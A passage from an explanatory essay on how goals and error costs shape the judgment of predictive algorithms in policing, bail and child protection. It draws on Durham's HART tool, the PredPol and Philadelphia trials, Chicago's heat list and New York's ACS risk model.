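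Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, took the same approach with its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which Manley cites as an example of explicit error weights. The force developed it with Geoffrey Barnes of the University of Cambridge, using about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012. HART is a random forest, a set of decision trees that each learn from a different random sample of the data. Its 509 trees use 34 facts about a suspect, such as age and criminal history, and each votes for one of three forecasts. High risk means a serious offence, such as murder, robbery or a sexual offence, within two years. Moderate risk means only less serious offending, and low risk means no offending. The force thought the worst error was to rate someone low risk who then committed a serious offence, so the developers built the model to avoid that error even if it made more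 errors of other kinds.

In a master's thesis that Barnes supervised, Urwin tested HART on all 14,882 of the force's custody events from 2013. The table shows the share that fell into each category.

| Forecast | Serious offence followed | Only lesser offences followed | No offence followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 6.3% | 10.0% | 2.2% |
| Moderate risk | 4.9% | 32.5% | 13.6% |
| Low risk | 0.7% | 5.8% | 24.0% |

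HART made the worst error 108 times, forecasting low risk for suspects who went on to commit a serious offence. Urwin concludes that the force can be 98% sure of avoiding this error, but that figure applies only to suspects forecast as low risk, 2.4% of whom went on to commit a serious offence. Of all the suspects who went on to commit one, HART had rated 47% as moderate or low risk. About two-thirds of its high-risk forecasts were also wrong.

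Urwin examined three of the 108 worst errors. All three suspects had been arrested for serious offences, but the police took no further action against two of them, and a court acquitted the third. The force may have been giving extra weight to avoiding some "dangerous errors" that were not errors. Changing the cost ratio can't correct for that, because the problem is in the label.

HART's cautious errors outnumbered its dangerous ones by 1.9 to 1 in the data its developers used to build it, and by 2.3 to 1 in 2013. Urwin calls figures like these cost ratios, but the number of errors of each kind doesn't show how bad anyone thinks they are. Someone at the hotline who considers a missed child twice as bad as a needless visit has a threshold of one third and should choose rule B, even though it misses 65 children and leads to only 25 needless visits. The counts also depend on who comes into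 custody, so HART's ratio could rise between the two data sets without any change to the model. An agency that wants others to be able to challenge its values should therefore publish the cost ratio it chose as well as the resulting errors.

Officials in the same organisation may also disagree. In 2016, Durham's custody officers made their own forecasts in 888 cases without seeing HART's. They rated 6.4% of suspects high risk, compared with HART's 15.1%, and agreed with only about one in ten of its high-risk forecasts. Urwin suspects that officers chose "moderate" to avoid being badly wrong in either direction. If so, they were weighing errors differently from the force. But they may just have judged the suspects' risk differently.

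In a later two-year comparison, HART was right 53.8% of the time and custody officers 52.2% (Thompson, 2022, *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*). Overall accuracy is a poor test of what the force wanted because it counts all errors equally, and the developers had deliberately accepted some loss of accuracy to have fewer dangerous errors. Durham stopped using HART in September 2020, citing the resources needed to keep refreshing the model and to meet ethical and legal standards.

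Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* lists the deliberate overestimation of people's risk among HART's serious flaws. Giving missed offenders a heavy weight is meant to overestimate some people's risk, so this is an objection to how the force weighted the errors. The public is likely to blame the police if someone they release commits a murder, but few people will hear of a suspect whom they treated too harshly. The main objection to asking officials how bad each error is is that they have a reason to weigh the errors by the blame they would face, while suspects are harmed when their risk is overestimated.

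HART's developers also fixed the error weights during training, although custody officers decide whether to hold a suspect, grant bail, prosecute, or offer an alternative to court. Wrongly rating someone high risk does more harm if it puts them in a cell than if it only keeps them off a diversion scheme, so one set of weights is unlikely to suit every decision. An omnipredictor would have let the force set a separate threshold for each.

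Some people would reject any ratio for certain decisions. In *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, Oswald, Grace, Urwin and Barnes (2018) would allow police to try unproven tools for a limited time under controlled conditions. But they hold that some decisions affect individuals and society so much that algorithms should have no influence on them.

### Asking the public

US law on pretrial detention weighs the government's interest in safety against the defendant's interest in liberty, but doesn't specify how. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson surveyed people on how they compare the harm of jail with the harm of crime. The questions included whether respondents would rather spend a month in jail or be the victim of a burglary, and how much time in jail would be as bad as a burglary.

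Economists more often ask what people would pay to avoid a crime. An essay in Inquest explains that the answers depend on how much money people have, since a rich person can offer more to avoid the same harm. Asking people to compare jail directly with crime avoids this problem. Respondents also imagine both harms happening to themselves. In *Common Law S4 Ep 7*, a University of Virginia School of Law podcast episode with Stevenson, the host describes this as a way to make people take the harm to the detainee seriously.

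The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Answers were similar across race, gender and social class, and among people who had been in jail or been victims of crime.

These answers imply very high thresholds. Let D be the harm that detention does to the person in jail and V the harm that a crime does to its victim. Detention harms the detainee even when the prediction is right, so a correct detention saves only V − D, while a mistaken one costs D. Putting c_FN = V − D and c_FP = D into the formula for the threshold gives

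t = D / (V − D + D) = D / V

For a month in jail and an aggravated assault, the median respondent's D and V are equal, so t is 100%. Jailing someone for a month to prevent one such assault is then justified only if the assault is otherwise certain. No risk tool can identify people who are anywhere near certain to commit one. Stevenson and Mayson cite a study of COMPAS in which people in the highest-risk group had only a 2.5% chance of being arrested for a violent offence within a month. At that rate, a court would have to jail 40 of them for a month to prevent one violent offence.

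Stevenson and Mayson conclude that detaining people to prevent crime almost never prevents enough harm to justify the harm it causes. They leave out wider effects, such as public fear and the expense of jails and prosecutions, because they expect these to arise on both sides of the comparison. They also leave out flight risk, so their conclusion doesn't cover courts that detain people only to make sure they return.

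The objection they take most seriously is that a defendant's welfare should count for less than a victim's, because the defendant is probably to blame for the risk. They reply that this conflicts with the presumption of innocence and the ban on punishing people before trial. But they admit that the intuition is strong and that ignoring it can seem unjust when there is good evidence that the defendant has threatened someone. The survey can't settle this, because it measures how bad each harm would be for the person who suffers it, not whose harm should count for more. A respondent might rather be burgled than spend a day in jail and still want the state to lock up likely burglars.

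### Inferring the weights from past policy

Researchers can infer values from what governments do instead of asking people what they value. A court that jails people for a month because they have a 2.5% chance of committing a violent offence is acting as if the offence were at least 40 times as bad as the month in jail.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, apply this idea to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid cash to poor families. An anti-poverty programme may favour a household because it stands to gain more than others, or because officials care more about households like it. The method separates these two reasons. The researchers first use a causal forest, a kind of random forest that estimates how much an intervention changes the outcomes of different people. They then look for the values that best explain why the programme gave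 some households priority over others. In simplified form, if household 1 ranked above household 2, then

w₁ × (a × H₁ + b × S₁) ≥ w₂ × (a × H₂ + b × S₂)

H and S are the household's gains in health and schooling, and a and b are the values of those gains. The welfare weight w is how much a gain to that household counts compared with the same gain to another household. Each pair of households gives another inequality, and a statistical model finds the weights that best fit the whole ranking.

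Suppose the programme would bring household 1 a total gain of 10 and household 2 a gain of 4. Ranking household 1 first makes sense as long as its weight is at least 0.4 times household 2's. Officials could therefore put household 1 first while giving it less weight than household 2, even though the ranking may look like favouritism.

The researchers also consider how the programme would have worked with different weights, for example if its designers had valued health more relative to education or had given every household the same weight. This could be useful even to people who reject the inferred weights, because it shows them what their own weights would lead to.

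The number of decisions limits how precise such inferences can be. If all we know about the hotline is that it chose rule A over the other three policies, its threshold could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.18. It might consider a missed child anywhere from less than five to 19 times as bad as a needless visit.

A more basic objection is that the inferred weights are only those that would make past policy reasonable, and officials may never have held them. If the designers of a programme misjudged who would benefit, their mistake will be counted as a preference. Rambachan faced the same difficulty in studying bail judges, and could separate mistakes from values only by assuming that some facts about defendants didn't affect the judges' values. Aims that nobody measured, such as making a programme easy to run, will also distort the weights.

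Even accurate weights would only describe what officials used to value, which may be what their critics want to change. The economist Maximilian Kasy argues more generally in *No Data in the Void* (Kasy, 2019) that evidence can help to choose a policy once somebody has decided how much each person's welfare counts, but can't determine how much it should count. He adds that relying on the market doesn't avoid the decision, because a market gives people weight in proportion to their income.

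### Combining different answers

People will often give different answers, whichever method an agency uses, and someone has to combine them. Suppose three groups have a say in the hotline's policy. A charity for abused children has a threshold of 0.04, the hotline's managers have one of 0.12, and a parents' association has one of 0.40. If each group decided alone, the charity would investigate everyone, the managers would choose rule A, and the parents would choose rule B.

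The median of the three thresholds is 0.12, which selects rule A. The mean is 0.187, just above the point where rule B becomes better. So the groups may agree on every fact and on giving each group an equal say, and still not know which rule to adopt.

Using the mean raises a further problem, because the result depends on how the opinions are expressed. The charity could express the same opinion by saying that its threshold is 0.04, that a missed child is 24 times as bad as a needless visit, or that a needless visit is about 0.042 times as bad as a missed child.

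| What the groups combine | Their three answers | Combined answer | Equivalent threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds, by median | 0.04, 0.12, 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.12 | A |
| Thresholds, by mean | 0.04, 0.12, 0.40 | 0.187 | 0.187 | B |
| How many times worse a missed child is, by mean | 24, 7.3, 1.5 | 10.9 | 0.084 | A |
| How bad a needless visit is as a fraction of a missed child, by mean | 0.042, 0.136, 0.667 | 0.282 | 0.220 | B |

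The median avoids this, because the managers are in the middle however the groups express their views. It is also harder to manipulate. If the hotline uses the mean of the thresholds, the managers can get rule A by claiming a threshold of 0.09 instead of 0.12, which brings the mean down to 0.177. Under the median, no group can get a rule it likes better by misstating its threshold. But the median does not depend on how far the other groups are from the middle, so the parents could raise their threshold from 0.40 to 0.90 without changing the result.

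At the parents' threshold, rule A has a net benefit of −33, so they would rather the hotline investigated no one than used rule A. Rule B has a positive net benefit at all three thresholds. If the hotline currently investigates no one, all three groups will therefore see rule B as an improvement, but only two will see rule A as one. If it currently investigates everyone, the charity will see either rule as worse. A procedure that requires unanimous consent to change would therefore allow only rule B in the first case and neither rule in the second.

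People may also dispute whether each group should get one vote. If the parents' association represents more than half of the people concerned, and each person counts separately, the median threshold is 0.40 and rule B wins. Some organ-allocation systems set weights by consulting several groups. Anyone who does this must first decide whom to count and how to combine their answers.

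## Predictive policing: how the verdict depends on the aim

Police forces have adopted crime-forecasting software to prevent crime, make better use of limited patrol time and rely less on officers' hunches. A study can test a program only against the aims its researchers measure, so the same program can succeed in one sound study and fail in another.

### Forecasting places and people

Place-based predictive policing forecasts where police will record crime. The best-known program is PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, which the Los Angeles Police Department began using in 2011 and dropped in 2020. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe its method, which adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks. It divides a city into squares 150 metres wide and estimates the rate of crime in square n at time t as

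λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The term μₙ is the square's usual rate of crime, estimated from the past year. The sum covers earlier crimes in the square, which happened at times tᵢ and temporarily raise the risk of more. Each crime sets off θ further crimes on average, and ω is how fast this effect fades. Suppose a square usually has 0.01 burglaries a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. A burglary there triples the estimated rate to 0.03, and a week later it is still about double the usual rate. In the trials, officers got a map of the 20 squares with the highest rates.

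PredPol uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. Another method, risk terrain modelling, also uses features of a place, such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings. Purves, Davis and Gilbert, in *5 Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, point out that the choice of method affects what the police do next. A department that knows only where crime is likely tends to send a patrol. If it also knows that thieves take cars from badly lit streets, it can ask the city to fix the lights.

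Person-based predictive policing forecasts who will offend or be harmed. Chicago's Strategic Subject List, often called the heat list, ranked people by their risk of shooting someone or being shot. In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office gave people points for past arrests and for being suspected of certain offences. It added more points for appearing in five or more crime reports, including as a victim or witness.

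### How patrols shape crime records

A crime enters police records only if somebody reports it or an officer finds it. Victims report many burglaries, but few people report a drug deal they took part in, so drug records largely reflect where officers looked. The Markup (2021), a news site that investigates technology, describes a 2016 study in which Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys show that people of all races use drugs at similar rates.

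New patrols can then reinforce the pattern. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of drug dealing, and police learn of it only by patrolling. Each month, software divides patrols between the districts in proportion to the previous month's recorded crimes. If officers happen to record 60 crimes in district A and 40 in district B, A gets 60% of the patrols. Those patrols then record about 60% of the next month's recorded crimes, so the forecasts keep looking accurate and the split never corrects itself.

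Where the districts differ slightly, the software exaggerates the difference. Let s be A's share of patrols this month and s′ its share next month, and let an hour of patrol find d_A crimes in A and d_B in B. Then

s′/(1 − s′) = (d_A/d_B) × s/(1 − s)

If A has 10% more dealing than B, the ratio of A's patrols to B's grows by 10% a month. Starting from an equal split, A would have 91% of the patrols after two years, though it has only 52% of the dealing.

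Reports from residents weaken this feedback loop because they don't depend on patrols. Suppose again that two districts have equal crime, and that residents report r crimes a month in each while patrols find D more across both. If A's share of the records was s the month before, it is now (r + sD)/(2r + D), so its distance from one half is multiplied by D/(2r + D) each month. With 20 reports per district and 10 discoveries, a 60% share falls to 52% after one month and 50.4% after two. If people in B are less willing to call the police, the records will still understate B's crime, but the error won't keep growing.

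The Los Angeles police chose PredPol partly because it didn't use arrests, as residents had said they feared a self-fulfilling prophecy. Purves and colleagues caution that a feedback loop is still possible without arrest data, since some crime reports come from officers who went looking for crime. Lum and Isaac's result is therefore a strong warning about drug records, but it doesn't show that forecasts of burglary or car theft have the same fault. Patrols can also reduce recorded crime by deterring it.

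### Forecast accuracy

Mohler and colleagues compared PredPol's algorithm with crime analysts in Los Angeles and Kent, England. For each 12-hour shift, the algorithm and an analyst each chose 20 squares per police division. The table shows the share of crimes that fell inside those squares when officers had not been sent to patrol them.

| Division | Algorithm | Analyst | Squares chosen at random |
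|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The algorithm clearly did better than the analysts, but it is harder to say whether it did well enough, because nobody had established that the analysts were good at predicting crime. Purves and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Ferguson's objection that both may be terrible at it, in which case beating the analysts isn't worth much money.

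The algorithm's choice of squares also changed far less over time than the analyst's. In Southwest, 97% of the algorithm's squares reappeared the next day and 62% were still there after 30 days, compared with 27% and 3% of the analyst's. Much of the algorithm's advantage may therefore come from repeatedly selecting places where crime is always high, while the analyst followed recent incidents. Mohler and colleagues found that the algorithm did much better than maps of crime from the last three or seven days, but a map of the whole past year would be a harder test.

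Accuracy looks different if one counts squares instead of crimes. Over 117 days in Southwest, the algorithm chose about 4,680 squares, and 46 crimes happened in them. Roughly 99 in 100 forecasts were therefore false alarms, even though the algorithm won the trial. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, reports a similar later result from Plainfield, New Jersey, where a 2023 analysis of about 23,600 Geolitica predictions found that they almost never matched a reported crime. That should disappoint anyone who expected officers to arrive as a crime happened. It is weaker evidence that the predictions are worse than other ways of choosing where to patrol, since any forecast for such a small area will usually miss.

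Effective patrols can make a forecast look less accurate by preventing the crimes it predicted. When officers patrolled the algorithm's squares in Southwest, the share of crimes that occurred inside them fell from 4.7% to 3.9%.

### Effects on crime

The Los Angeles researchers also tested whether the forecasts reduced crime. On each of 510 days across three divisions, a random draw determined whether officers got the algorithm's map or the analyst's. The maps looked the same, and nobody told officers or their commanders which was which.

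Mohler and colleagues based their main result on how crime varied with the time officers spent in the squares, not on a comparison of algorithm days with analyst days. On algorithm days, each extra 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that means 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, or 7.4%. The estimate for analyst days was about half as large and not statistically significant.

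Officers received a map at random, but how long they spent in the squares depended on how much spare time they had, and they presumably had less on days with a lot of crime. Patrol time could therefore be lower when crime was higher, even if the patrols prevented no crime. The estimates for the two maps are also too imprecise to tell apart, because the difference between them is smaller than its standard error.

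In a direct comparison, Foothill division recorded 346 crimes on 62 algorithm days and 347 on 62 analyst days. This makes the 7.4% much less secure than a figure from a randomised trial would normally be. It doesn't show that the algorithm was useless, because daily variation could easily hide an effect as small as the one the researchers estimated. Two of the researchers had also founded PredPol, and three others sat on its advisory board.

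Kent Police later stopped using PredPol. The force thought the software forecast crime well but could not show that it had reduced crime. In Los Angeles, the police department's inspector general found too little data to say whether PredPol had worked. Officers had inconsistently recorded the time they spent in the squares, and nobody noticed until the program had been running for almost ten years.

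Another randomised trial, in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2012, covered six districts, according to The Journalist's Resource's *The effectiveness of predictive policing*. Each month, a statistical model built by the police department identified small areas at high risk of property crime. The model's data included past property crimes and juvenile arrests, according to the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Micro Places*. The National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment, Final Report* (2014) found no statistical evidence that crime fell. With so few districts, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. Its researchers advised that future trials ensure both groups use the same tactics and the same effort, so that any difference comes from the forecasts.

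*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) tested different ways for police to use crime forecasts. It randomly assigned 20 districts to four conditions. In the first, officers learned at roll-call which squares on the map the software had forecast as likely crime locations. In the second and third, a marked or an unmarked car also patrolled those squares for eight hours a day. In the fourth, police carried on as usual without the software. The experiment covered property crime for three months, then reassigned the districts and covered violent crime for another three.

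Districts with marked cars had 31% fewer property crimes in and around the squares than districts without the software, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.208). Roll-call briefings and unmarked cars brought no reduction. Violent crime was higher with marked cars and with briefings, but so little occurred in the squares that these differences could easily be due to chance.

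Even if the 31% reduction is right, it amounts to few crimes. The five districts without the software had 68 property crimes in and around the squares during the relevant shifts, or about 14 each in three months. A 31% reduction would prevent about four crimes per district, or one for every 170 hours the car was on duty, not counting any effect after it left. The Los Angeles estimate was one crime prevented for every 17 hours in the squares. The two figures measure patrol time differently, but the gap is large enough to matter to a police chief deciding whether to use the car elsewhere.

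The software in Philadelphia also worked under handicaps. It had to pick three squares in every district, however quiet, and it varied them slightly at random because officers in another city had found it boring to return to the same place. Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher (2019), in *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer’s craft*, report that some officers thought the forecasts ignored what they knew about the streets and worried that staying in the squares kept them from helping colleagues. Others said the software had added to their knowledge.

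*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) provides better evidence that sending police to forecast areas can reduce crime. It studies a large urban area that used PredPol. According to the newsletter Plausibly Exogenous (2021), the software there at first based its squares on five types of offence, including robbery and car theft, and later added home and business burglaries. The change moved some squares for reasons other than a change in local crime, so Jabri could estimate the effect of the extra police, and found that serious property crime fell. This shows that police presence can deter such crime, but not that PredPol chooses places better than a simple map would.

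Rigorous trials are still scarce. The R Street Institute cites a 2024 review that screened 161 studies of place-based prediction and found only six randomised field trials that checked whether crime had moved elsewhere. At a 2025 workshop of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, participants called for randomised trials.

### Shootings and arrests in Chicago

The stated aim of Chicago's heat list was to reduce gun violence. In *Predictions put into practice*, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated a 2013 pilot that gave local commanders the names of the 426 people the model rated most at risk. They compared these people with similar people not on the list and examined the citywide trend in homicides.

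People on the list were neither more nor less likely to be shot or killed, and the citywide figures showed no effect either. But those on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers may have used the list to find suspects for unsolved cases.

A detective who wants to solve more shootings might consider the extra arrests a success if the police arrested the right people, but the study doesn't show whether they did. The pilot failed if the aim was to keep people on the list alive. If officers looked first at people on the list, the extra arrests aren't evidence that the list was accurate, because the list helped produce them.

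The prediction may have been less of a problem than what police did with it. Focused deterrence also singles out a small number of people at high risk of violence, but officials warn them directly and offer them social services and community support. A recent review, *Focused deterrence can reduce crime* (2026), finds consistent evidence that it works, although many programmes struggle to deliver it as planned. The review suggests that a list of people at risk can be useful if the people on it are offered help, though it did not test forecasting software.

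### Racial disparity, compared with what

The Markup and the news site Gizmodo analysed more than 5.9 million PredPol predictions for dozens of American police forces. They found persistent differences in race and income between the neighbourhoods that the software targeted and those it did not.

PredPol's founders had reached a more reassuring conclusion. Purves and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Brantingham, one of the founders, and Valasik, which compared arrests in Los Angeles when officers followed the algorithm's map with arrests when they followed an analyst's. The proportions of arrests by racial and ethnic group did not differ significantly between the two. Officers made more arrests in the places the algorithm chose, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the higher crime rate there.

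Both findings can be true because one measures arrests per resident and the other measures arrests per crime. Suppose the forecast squares have 50 recorded crimes and 10 arrests per 1,000 residents, and the rest of the city has 20 crimes and 5 arrests per 1,000. People in the squares face twice the risk of arrest, yet police make fewer arrests per crime there, 20% compared with 25%. Arrests per crime is the relevant measure for someone who asks whether police respond to crime evenly, but a resident who wants to be no more likely than anyone else to be stopped will care more about arrests per resident.

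An algorithm can match human analysts and still be unjust if analysts already send officers to the wrong places, or officers already arrest too many Black and Latino people. Purves and colleagues therefore think that parity with human decisions may be too low a standard. But a city that rejects the algorithm for this reason and goes back to its analysts will have the same disparity.

PredPol can therefore satisfy someone who wants better forecasts and a racial balance no worse than before, and still not satisfy someone who wants police to treat neighbourhoods equally.

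### Six uses of the same evidence

People who accept that a system has found bias may still draw opposite conclusions. For *Evidence of What, for Whom?*, Ziosi and Pruss (2024) interviewed 18 people, most in the Chicago area, about an algorithm that University of Chicago researchers had published in 2022. No police department was using it. Seven of the interviewees worked for community organisations, six were researchers, and five worked in or with the public sector, including two from the police.

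Its developers designed it both to forecast crime and to reveal bias in law enforcement. They found that when crime rose in wealthier neighbourhoods, arrests rose too, while arrests in poorer neighbourhoods fell without a matching fall in crime. The developers blamed stretched police resources and a tendency to prioritise wealthier areas, and they recommended moving patrols to where the need was greater.

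Ziosi and Pruss identified six uses that people made of this evidence. Some wanted to reform how police allocate patrols, as the developers did. Others used it to reject such algorithms altogether, or to argue that crime has structural causes and is more than individuals harming each other. Some wanted to use the data to expose the authorities' conduct, and some wanted to focus on healing families and communities. More powerful participants used the evidence to reaffirm their own authority or existing arrangements.

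The first two uses conflict. If wealthy areas get more than their share of policing, a reformer might send more officers to poor ones. Someone who regards policing as the harm will think this adds to the harm done to the people who already suffer most from it. A more precise measure of the bias wouldn't settle their disagreement.

The study had 18 interviewees, many found through other participants, so it can't show how common each view is. Only eight knew the algorithm directly. Ziosi and Pruss also take a side, arguing that the experience of communities affected by imprisonment should come first. But even a small sample can show that evidence of bias doesn't by itself determine the remedy.

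### Crime prevention as the core goal

One response is to decide what policing is for and judge the software by that. Purves and Jenkins (2023), in *A Machine Learning Evaluation Framework for Place-based Algorithmic Patrol Management*, start from what police do in a democracy, such as arresting offenders, helping people in danger and keeping order. They conclude that the core goal is to prevent crime and disorder, ideally by deterrence.

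Purves and Jenkins put limits on how police may pursue this aim. Police must respect constitutional rights, be reasonably competent, avoid causing more harm than they prevent, enforce the law equally and keep the public's trust. Police also need evidence that their methods meet these conditions. Purves and Jenkins therefore recommend that when a department introduces a system, it decide how it will measure the system's effects, and that it change or replace the system if it damages public trust or leads to unequal enforcement.

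The Los Angeles trial offers some evidence on crime and on the racial balance of arrests, but little on the harm that patrols might do. Mohler and colleagues estimated that using the algorithm across the city would save $17.3 million a year compared with no patrols in the squares. They counted what crime costs victims, offenders, the police and the courts. They left out the cost of the patrols themselves and any harm to people whom officers stopped without good reason, which is an example of omitted payoff bias.

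Purves and Jenkins think a randomised trial would be the best way to get the evidence, but they regard it as an experiment on a community and think a research ethics board would not approve it. As a partial substitute, they suggest building on practices that already have support, such as patrols that stay for 10 to 15 minutes, the length that research indicates deters crime best. They accept that people may disagree about whether this is enough.

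The core goal also doesn't rank different kinds of crime and disorder. Purves and Jenkins ask whether a department with limited resources should focus on car thefts, sexual assaults on a campus or drunken disorder near bars, and they want residents to help decide. The developers of a forecasting system face this choice at the outset, when they select the crimes it will predict. Purves and colleagues observe that such systems are used mostly for street crime, partly because there is more data on it, and little for white-collar crime. A program could reduce burglary and count as a success even if residents would rather the police had gone after employers who steal wages.

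### Thacher's criticism of scientific policing

In *The Aspiration of Scientific Policing* (2019), the policy scholar David Thacher doubts that we can use a list of measured effects to judge whether a way of policing is right. He is responding to a 2018 National Academies report on proactive policing, the practice of trying to prevent crime instead of waiting for calls.

One objection is that a forecast's value varies from city to city, depending on the local data, the types of crime and what officers do when they arrive. Studies usually find that police can reduce crime on a street corner by giving it sustained attention, whether by fining landlords, searching cars or simply being present. But these studies don't show what happens across a whole city when police concentrate on such places. For example, one Philadelphia crackdown on drug corners may have overloaded the courts and led judges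 to dismiss more cases. Results from Los Angeles, Shreveport and Philadelphia are therefore a poor guide to what another city can expect, even if each study is sound.

Thacher's deeper objection is that a policy can be morally wrong whatever its measured effects. Milwaukee had a rule, which did not involve forecasting, that threatened landlords with large fines if their tenants became a "nuisance", for instance by calling the emergency number more than twice in 30 days. Many of the callers were victims of domestic violence, and police pressed landlords to evict them. The National Academies report noted that the study of this rule had no comparison group and so could not confirm that the rule had caused harm. Thacher replies that it doesn't matter whether total evictions rose, because a rule that makes a woman choose between enduring abuse and losing her home is wrong even if kind officials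 decline to enforce it.

Forecasts can raise similar problems. Thacher notes that American courts let officers treat behaviour as suspicious more readily in a "high crime area", so officially labelling a street a hot spot reduces the rights of everyone on it. If a forecast has the same effect, people in the square it marks lose some protection even if nobody is arrested, and a trial that counted only crimes and arrests would not detect the loss.

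Purves and Jenkins escape part of this criticism because they treat rights and equality as limits on crime prevention, not as costs to weigh against it. But they say New York's policy of stopping and frisking people on the street may have been disproportionate because there was little evidence that it reduced crime, which seems to imply that better crime figures could have helped to justify it. Thacher criticises such campaigns on more direct grounds. In many cities, commanders pressed officers to make more stops without properly teaching them what counts as reasonable suspicion, and officers then recorded huge numbers of stops without adequate legal justification. Purves and Jenkins could agree with this criticism without a study of crime rates, since they also object to unconstitutional searches.

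Measurement is still useful under Thacher's argument, because he accepts that consequences matter and denies only that they are all that matters. If a police chief defends a program by saying that it prevents shootings, whether it does is a factual question that examining the chief's reasons can't answer. Measurement is least useful when someone objects to the reasons themselves, as with a rule that punishes people for asking for help.

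### Those who reject the goal

Police abolitionists reject the starting point that Purves and Jenkins share with most of the researchers. They argue that policing has always been a means of controlling Black people and other minorities, and that better tools only help it do so. Purves and colleagues cite as an example Hamid Khan, director of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which campaigned against PredPol and calls itself "fiercely abolitionist".

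Abolitionists would not accept the software under any standard of success. As with bail software, good results might even strengthen their opposition, so an abolitionist and a supporter could disagree more after reading the same favourable trial.

Abolitionists do not speak for everyone most affected by policing. Purves and colleagues cite a Gallup poll in which 61% of Black Americans wanted the police to spend the same amount of time in their area, and 19% wanted them to spend more. Other surveys show Black Americans trust the police much less than White Americans do. People can distrust the police and still want them nearby, particularly if nobody else will come when they call. The poll is a reason not to assume that residents share the abolitionists' goal, but it doesn't show that they would choose police over other services if they could have either.

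### Findings that survive the disagreement

People with different views of policing can agree more easily that a tool has failed than that it has succeeded. When a tool doesn't achieve its stated aim, even its supporters lose their reason for using it. Chicago's heat list is the clearest case. Someone who trusts the police and wants fewer shootings can agree with an abolitionist that the pilot didn't reduce shootings. Only people who valued the extra arrests would have a reason to keep the list, and they would have to defend it as a way of finding suspects, which was not its purpose.

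The place-based trials support a weaker conclusion. Those in Shreveport and Philadelphia did not show a reduction in crime, but both were too small to rule one out. What a city should do then depends on who bears the burden of proof. Purves and Jenkins put it on the police, because people who exercise the state's power should have evidence for their methods. A chief short of officers might reply that there is no better evidence for the old patrol routes. Both sides have a reason to want the department to record where officers go and what they do there, which Los Angeles failed to do consistently for most of a decade.

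A faulty measure of crime is also a problem for people on both sides. In the example of the two districts with equal drug dealing, the software unfairly sends more police to A and gives the chief a false picture of where drugs are sold. A chief who cares only about catching dealers therefore has as much reason as a civil rights lawyer to reject that data.

Some programmes fail because of how they treat people. Sheriff's deputies in Pasco County repeatedly visited the homes of people the algorithm had flagged, including children, often at night. According to the R Street Institute, former deputies said they were ordered to pressure these people until they moved away or sued. In 2024 the sheriff's office settled a lawsuit, admitted that it had violated residents' constitutional rights and agreed to end the programme permanently. Purves and Jenkins would reject the programme because it breached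 their limits on crime prevention, Thacher could judge it without knowing its effect on the crime rate, and an abolitionist would have opposed it from the start.

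## Who settles the goal at present

New York City's child-protection agency, the Administration for Children's Services (ACS), handles about 50,000 investigations a year. Its quality-assurance unit can review about 3,000 of them while they are open, and since 2018 ACS has used a machine-learning model to pick which ones. Just Tech's *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* reports that the agency developed the model itself, with help from academic consultants, after the deaths of two children. Public officials were therefore responsible for every choice in it.

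### From state law to the family court

The table draws on NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), the city's own list of the algorithms it uses, and on The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025), which relies partly on an internal audit.

| Part of the system | Who settles it | Present choice |
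|---|---|---|
| Which reports lead to an investigation | State legislature | Any report of abuse or neglect |
| Purpose of the model | ACS | Choosing open cases for an extra review |
| Target variable | ACS and its data team | Substantiated physical or sexual abuse within 24 months |
| Label for each past case | Caseworkers | Whether they found the allegation substantiated |
| Threshold | The staffing budget | Roughly the riskiest 6% |
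| What follows a high rank | Reviewers | A check on the investigation, sometimes with more interviews |
| Removal of a child | Usually a family court | A ruling on evidence that doesn't mention the score |

ACS calls the outcome "severe harm", but a child hospitalized because of neglect doesn't count unless staff also substantiate abuse. The agency's own caseworkers also decide the label, so if they substantiate allegations more readily against some families than others, the model will learn to rank those families higher. In its internal audit, ACS accepted that the training data probably contained "some implicit and systemic biases", but also found that the model predicted harm better than the criteria it had used before, such as whether the child was under one year old.

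State law determines which families ACS investigates, but not how the model ranks them. *Mother sues NYC, saying ACS harassed her family with false abuse reports* (Max, 2026) quotes the agency's position that the law requires it to assess a child's home after any report, even one that may be false. The article covers Katie Valdez's lawsuit against the city over more than a year of caseworker visits. Her former partner has pleaded guilty to filing false reports. Past investigations are among the model's inputs, so false reports could also raise a family's score. A legislature can choose the outcome to predict, as New York's did when it told bail judges to consider only the risk of flight, but here it left that choice to the agency.

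ACS can also change the system without new legislation. In 2025 it extended the model to families on CARES, an alternative to a traditional investigation. It also retrained the model on cases from 2012 to 2022. The city's report lists both changes as an update to the tool, although the first changed which families the agency scores.

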